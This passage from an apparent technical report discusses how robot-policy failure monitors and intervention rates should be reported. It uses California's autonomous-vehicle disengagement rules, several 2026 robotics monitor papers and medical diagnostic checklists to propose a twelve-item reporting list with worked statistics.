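It can also help locate a fault. The SAFE-style detector in the RESCUE experiments ranked failures well but missed its false-alarm target, so an engineer could try recalibrating it on the new tasks. Changing the threshold is less likely to help a detector that does well on whole rollouts but poorly on their early parts, as steps-since-progress did, because the evidence arrives late.

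Even then, the AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which nobody would accept. If an operator can accept at most 3% false alarms, 97% of that range is irrelevant. The detection rate at a few acceptable false-alarm rates is more informative.

### California's disengagement reports

Many self-driving car companies have published intervention counts without a common trigger. From 2014, California required companies testing there to report each year how often their cars left autonomous mode, which the state called a disengagement. The last reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

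According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, a disengagement occurred when the system detected a failure in its own technology, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The number of disengagements therefore depended on both the sensitivity of the car's fault detection and the driver's caution.

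The California DMV describes the old requirement more broadly in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules. The department says companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. If companies differed this much in how they read the rule, they would have counted different events.

Suppose two companies each drive identical cars for 100,000 miles on the same roads. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 100 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision seems likely, and they take over 10 times. The first company reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles and the second reports one per 10,000, so the first company's cars appear ten times worse even though only the drivers' instructions differ.

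The reports also left out some driving. Companies did not have to include simulations, driving on private roads, tests in other states, or driving under a deployment permit, which commercial service requires. When a company moved its most reliable cars from testing to commercial service, the reports no longer included their miles. The California DMV warned in its press release that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

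### What replaced them

On 28 April 2026, the state adopted new rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules end disengagement reporting, which the department removed because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The Assembly's paper also confirms this change. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of the testing rules, contains the new definitions and reporting duties.

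| New report | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
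| Distance | Miles driven in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |

Companies with any type of permit must also submit crash reports in the federal format. For cars in testing, the monthly reports on distance and hard braking became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect.

The definition of hard braking is the most useful for comparisons. It specifies how strongly and how long the car must brake, so two companies with the same recordings should get the same count. Each report must also include what the system recorded as the reason for braking, how far away the object was and how fast the car was approaching it. Readers can then distinguish a sudden stop for a pedestrian from one with no recognised object.

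Companies still have to use judgement to identify system failures. The definition includes cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", but sets no numerical limit for either. A company also has to decide whether the driver took over because of a malfunction or as a precaution. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so companies aren't penalised for having cautious drivers, but a company could still classify a doubtful case in its own favour.

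The companies had pressed for the change. They opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety, and the department agreed. It also dropped a proposed requirement to explain what caused each hard-braking event, because collecting that information would take too much work.

The new figures still don't allow a fair comparison of braking rates. Hard braking counts only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, but the distance reports combine miles from all public roads. If one company tests mainly on 25 mph streets and another on faster roads, the first will report fewer braking events per mile even if its cars brake as often.

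## What should a report of intervention results state?

Robot laboratories have no shared trigger like California's numerical definition of hard braking, so each has to describe its own. Kim and colleagues ask authors to report the detector specification and the calibration sets. The list below adds what readers need to interpret the rates.

### A reporting list

Any paper that gives an intervention rate should report at least items 1 to 9. A paper that claims its monitor improves results should also report items 10 to 12.

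1. The failure score and the software versions. A small change in the software can alter the results. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, changed one constant in the collision detection of PhysX, a physics engine, to its value in a later release. A policy called LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 simulated rollouts instead of 89.

2. The trigger rule and the threshold value, including the condition for ending an intervention. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, tested monitors that pause a real robot arm when something blocks its path. A detector modelled on FIPER signalled correctly in 16 of 20 trials but recognised that the path was clear again in only 7, and the robot finished the task in 6. With their own monitor, PATCH, the figures were 18, 18 and 17.

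3. How and when the authors chose the threshold. A threshold picked after looking at the test results makes the detector seem better than it is.

4. The calibration set: how many successes and failures it contains, and from which tasks, policy version and disturbances. This determines which rollouts the false-alarm target covers and how far the true rate may differ from it by chance.

5. The nominal and realised false-alarm rates, with counts and an interval for the realised one. In the RESCUE experiments, a nominal 5% turned into anything from 2.3% to 26.5%.

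6. The detection rate, with counts, and the time of the alarms. An alarm may be correct but come too late for a recovery.

7. The failure prevalence without intervention. Otherwise a low intervention rate could mean a reliable robot or an insensitive detector.

8. The response to an alarm. The same alarm may do little harm if it starts a short recovery script and a lot if it triggers a reset.

9. The unit of the intervention rate, such as the share of rollouts or the share of time.

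10. The cost of the response, of a false alarm and of a missed failure, even if the authors can only estimate it.

11. Results over a range of thresholds. Authors can calculate at least the alarm rates from recorded scores.

12. Three baselines. Never intervening shows whether the monitor helps at all. Random alarms at the same rate show whether it matters which rollouts the detector picks. Stopping every rollout at a fixed time shows whether the score does more than measure elapsed time.

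Items 5 to 7 need only four counts: failing rollouts with and without an alarm, and successful rollouts with and without one.

### The list applied to RESCUE

The table applies the list to the steps-since-progress detector that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus.

| Item | What the paper gives | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score and versions | Chunks of 8 steps since the gripper last moved more than 1 cm; no software versions | Partly |
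| 2. Trigger rule and threshold | No threshold value | No |
| 3. How and when chosen | On validation rollouts, for 5% false alarms, then tested on other rollouts | Yes |
| 4. Calibration set | Same policy and ten base tasks as the test; no number of rollouts | Partly |
| 5. False-alarm rates | 5% nominal, 7.25% realised; no counts or interval | Partly |
| 6. Detection and alarm time | 87.9%, on average at step 133 of 220; no counts or interval | Partly |
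| 7. Failure prevalence | 66 of 481 rollouts (13.7%) | Yes |
| 8. Response | A reset, calculated rather than carried out, or a recovery script of 20 or 30 steps | Yes |
| 9. Unit | Cost per completed task; no intervention rate (18.3% of rollouts by arithmetic) | Partly |
| 10. Costs | One per reset, 0.1 per median successful rollout; no damage | Partly |
| 11. Range of thresholds | A second threshold, chosen for lowest cost | Partly |
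| 12. Baselines | All three | Yes |

Readers can infer some of the missing numbers from the published rates and average alarm times, which are consistent with 15 false alarms in 207 successful test rollouts and 29 detections in 33 failures. These 240 rollouts are about half of the 481. If these counts are right, and if rollouts of the same base task are treated as independent, the 95% Wilson interval is 4.4 to 11.6% for the false-alarm rate and 73 to 95% for the detection rate. The observed false-alarm rate of 7.25% would then be compatible with the 5% target, but not with the 1.01% at which resets would break even.

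The threshold is harder to recover. The count of stalled chunks rises by at most one every eight steps, and the false alarms came at step 62 on average, so the threshold can't be much above seven chunks. To reproduce the alarms, a laboratory would have to repeat the calibration.

The cost intervals are more informative than intervals for the detection rates would be, because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the threshold again in each of 1,000 resamples of the data. The cost intervals therefore include chance variation from both calibration and testing.

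### What a live monitor hides

The RESCUE false-alarm rates come from rollouts that ran to the end without intervention. A robot in service doesn't produce such data, because after an intervention no one can observe how the rollout would have ended without it.

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 rollouts with a live monitor. The detector alarms in 170 of them, and someone intervenes each time. Of the other 830, 810 succeed and 20 fail. The log fits many different detectors:

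| How many of the 170 alarms were correct | Failure prevalence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 17.3% |
| 80 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All | 19% | 89.5% | 0% |

Collecting more rollouts of the same kind doesn't show whether the robot needed help, because each new alarm leads to an intervention that prevents anyone from seeing how the robot would have done alone. Asking the people who intervened gives only their opinion, and supervisors in the Q-OIL experiments often stepped in without improving on the robot's intended actions.

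### Silent runs

The most direct remedy is a silent run, in which the software logs alarms but nobody acts on them. A silent run provides all four counts, but only if the robot is allowed to fail. On a real robot, a person usually stands by to prevent damage, and stopping the robot can affect the results.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its monitor, MIND, splits a policy's internal activations into features that correspond to recognisable facts, such as the gripper being near a bowl, and computes a failure score from them. On a real arm, the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in these attempts showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% in simulated rollouts with OpenVLA. The main version of MIND had an AUROC of 0.70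 on one real task and 0.60 on the other, with intervals that included chance. Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings for these results.

A report of silent runs should state how many runs a person stopped, when they were stopped, and how they were counted. Silent runs, like calibration sets, go out of date.

### Randomly withheld interventions

A robot in service can keep its monitor on and ignore a random share of the alarms. In the example with 170 alarms, suppose the software ignores each alarm with a probability of 20% and ends up ignoring 34. If 18 of those rollouts succeed anyway and 16 fail, an estimated 53% of all alarms were false.

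The calculation also works if the probability varies between alarms. Let $q_i$ be the probability of withholding the response to alarm $i$, and $S$ the number of successful rollouts without an alarm. The estimated number of false alarms $\hat N$ and the estimated false-alarm rate $\hat F$ are

$$\hat N = \sum_{\substack{i\ \text{withheld,}\\ \text{successful}}} \frac{1}{q_i}, \qquad \hat F = \frac{\hat N}{\hat N + S}.$$

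Here each of the 18 successes counts for 1/0.2 = 5 alarms, so $\hat N$ is 90 and the false-alarm rate is 90/(90 + 810) = 10%. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 34 is 37 to 69%, which puts the false-alarm rate between about 7 and 13%. If no interventions had been withheld, we could only have said that the rate was between 0 and 17%.

The same data show whether intervening helps. Because the alarms that get a response are chosen at random, the engineer can compare success rates after alarms with and without a response, as in a randomised trial.

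The drawback is that 16 rollouts in the example fail without help. An engineer shouldn't withhold a stop that may prevent a collision or an injury. Setting $q_i$ to zero for such alarms keeps people safe, but the estimate then covers only the other alarms. The software has to choose at random which alarms to ignore, since an operator would tend to ignore those that look harmless. After the software has ignored one alarm, it should also ignore later ones in the same rollout, unless they signal danger. The report should state the probabilities and any exceptions.

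### Branching in a simulator

Branching from saved states, as in the RESCUE experiments, shows both outcomes only if the restored situation matches the original. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly while objects are touching. Movements drifted apart by millimetres to centimetres in one simulator and by 0.2 to 1 mm within 500 steps in another. Their auditing tool, SimuGuard, therefore rebuilds the scene and repeats every recorded command from the start.

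The RESCUE experiments used a different engine, MuJoCo, and their test replays reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. But a stricter check showed that the observations in the restored rollouts did not match the originals in scenes with simulated sensor noise. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues corrected the error and reran those branches. A report should state what its replay check compared, because matching joint positions don't guarantee that the policy receives the same images.

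The simulator can also cause the failure. In one rollout, LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one 4 ms step, although the robot wasn't touching it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. PhysX had wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket and pushed them apart. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an error.

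Such errors distort any assessment of a monitor. LingBot-VA's failure rate fell from 11% to 2% in the test of the changed PhysX constant. If a detector flags 80% of failures and 10% of successful rollouts, that drop would raise the share of its alarms that are false from 50% to 86%. The RESCUE results are probably less affected, because Zhou and colleagues found these errors in only 2 of 400 rollouts in LIBERO, on which LIBERO-Plus is based.

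### Three papers with part of the list

Ahmed and colleagues list MIND's constants in one short table. The threshold allows false alarms in 5% of the successful rollouts used to set it, and the alarm requires three frames in a row above the threshold. The table also gives the lengths of the time windows over which MIND averages its features. The team fixed all these values before fitting the alarm. The table doesn't give the threshold values themselves, and there would be one for each policy because MIND fits a new score for each.

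The paper also gives realised false-alarm rates, but they are easy to misread without counts. On the real robot, the rate is 13% for the task of putting a pot and its lid on a stove. Since 11 of the 19 attempts failed, that is one false alarm in eight successes, with a Wilson interval from 2 to 47%. The paper does include a time baseline, an alarm that sounds once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. This alarm sounded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND.

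The PATCH monitor predicts how the image should change along the robot's planned path and looks for lasting differences from that prediction. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues set the threshold for unusual differences at the 99.5th percentile of the training data before they scored any test recordings. The software logs the threshold for every frame and links each score to its recording, so an auditor with the logs could check whether anyone had changed the threshold later.

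The printed description omits the number of consecutive frames needed to start or end an intervention. The test used short windows instead of whole rollouts. A quarter of these windows contained a lasting obstruction by design, so the results can't show how often PATCH would intervene in normal use.

The SimuGuard paper treats its error detector much like a robot monitor. It lists every parameter with its unit, including a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s and a minimum change in velocity of 0.35 m/s within 4 ms. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged rollouts. On the RoboLab benchmark, they judged only 26% of the checked flags to be real errors, so the published correction relies on their review rather than the raw flags.

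A monitor paper could report how much its intervention results depend on the settings, as the SimuGuard paper does for its correction. SimuGuard repeats a flagged rollout with a limit on how fast the physics engine can push objects apart. Zhou, Wu and colleagues planned their comparison of different limits and ways of applying them before running it. LingBot-VA's success rate on the five container tasks rose from 83.1% to between 86.2% and 91.9%, depending on the setting, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size. In 133 rollouts without an error, the limits that lasted only a short time changed no outcome.

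### What medicine asks for

The accuracy of a medical test also depends on a cut-off. In STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to define the cut-off, give the reason for it, and separate cut-offs fixed in advance from those found by exploring the data. They also ask for a table of test results against true diagnoses, and for the precision of the accuracy estimates. For a robot monitor, these requirements correspond to items 2, 3, 5 and 6 on the list.

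Medical studies also have a version of the hidden-outcome problem. If only patients who test positive get a more thorough examination, the study overlooks many cases that the test missed. With a live robot monitor, the missing outcomes are those of the rollouts that raised an alarm, because only the others run to their natural end. A robot checklist would therefore need an item that STARD doesn't have, on how the researchers found out what would have happened without the intervention.

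Robotics doesn't seem to have an equivalent, and no robotics standard appears to require authors to publish the alarm threshold of a learned failure detector or the data used to set it. Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218 and ANSI/RIA R15.06 as the industrial standards for physical safety, but these cover industrial robots and their installation, not the reporting of experiments. Guidance on testing robot policies, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues summarise it, covers the number of trials, the test conditions and statistical uncertainty, so a paper could follow all of it and still leave out the threshold.

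### Is this too much to ask?

Most of this list takes little work to report. The score, trigger rule, threshold, calibration set and response are already in a study's configuration files and notes. Releasing the recorded scores and outcomes would let readers calculate the alarm rates at any threshold. With OpenVLA-OFT, a rollout has at most about 27 checks, so 240 rollouts produce fewer than 7,000 numbers. Recording a simulator's full state takes longer, and SimuGuard's recording added 23% to the running time in LIBERO.

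Silent runs on a real robot take the most effort. Even 400 successful rollouts leave a confidence interval for the false-alarm rate that is several percentage points wide. A small laboratory can't be expected to run that many, but it can report its counts and accept a wide interval.

A company that considers its score a trade secret could still publish the counts, the false-alarm target, the calibration set and the response to alarms. Readers could then interpret the intervention rate, although they couldn't reproduce the alarms. They would learn little from the threshold of a secret score. SentryVLA's threshold of 8.16, for example, is meaningful only to a reader who knows how SentryVLA measures distance. An independent tester could run the sealed detector on rollouts the company hasn't seen. If a company also keeps its failure prevalence secret, readers have no basis for treating a low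 intervention rate as a sign of reliability.

A more serious objection is that results over many thresholds let authors highlight whichever one did best on the test. The effect can be large in a small test. Suppose a score is pure noise and the test has 20 failures and 20 successes. As the threshold moves down the sorted scores, Youden's $J$ rises by 1/20 at every failure and falls by 1/20 at every success. It therefore follows a random walk that starts and ends at zero, and the average height of its peak is

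$$\mathbb{E}[\max J] = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\binom{40}{20+k}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.17.$$

At its best threshold, this worthless detector would average 59% balanced accuracy instead of 50%. With 200 failures and 200 successes, the peak of $J$ averages only 0.06. It is better to fix the threshold before the test, as PATCH did. The report can then mark that threshold and label the others as exploratory. Hiding the others wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers could still search through them privately.

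### Why not use one false-alarm rate for everyone?

A simpler alternative is to compare all detectors at the same false-alarm rate, say 5%. Readers would get one detection rate per detector, and authors couldn't choose a threshold that favors their own detector. This works well for ranking failure scores on the same rollouts from the same policy.

The comparison has to use the realised false-alarm rate, since detectors with the same nominal rate can produce very different numbers of false alarms. It also has to specify the conditions in which that rate was measured, as the PATCH experiments show. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues used rollouts in undisturbed scenes to set comparable thresholds for several of the rival detectors, and in the test all four detectors below had false-alarm rates of 1 to 5% in such scenes.

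| Detector | False alarms, undisturbed scene | False alarms, change outside the robot's path | False alarms, brief obstruction | Lasting obstructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |
| FIPER-style | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| Action confidence | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| Unfamiliar images | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |

The detector for unfamiliar images has the fewest false alarms and the highest detection rate in undisturbed scenes, but it would interrupt the robot almost constantly in a workshop where people often reach into the scene.

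No single rate suits every use. For OpenVLA-OFT in the RESCUE experiments, the break-even rate was about 1% without damage and about 11% if each failure did damage equal to one reset. A detector that is best at 5% may not be best at either of these rates. Small tests also limit which rates are possible, because with 20 successful rollouts the realised rate can only be a multiple of 5%.

A shared false-alarm rate also doesn't determine the intervention rate, which still depends on the failure prevalence and the detection rate. Authors who want to rank detectors could report the detection rate at realised false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10%, if they have enough successful rollouts. They would still need to report the threshold the robot used.
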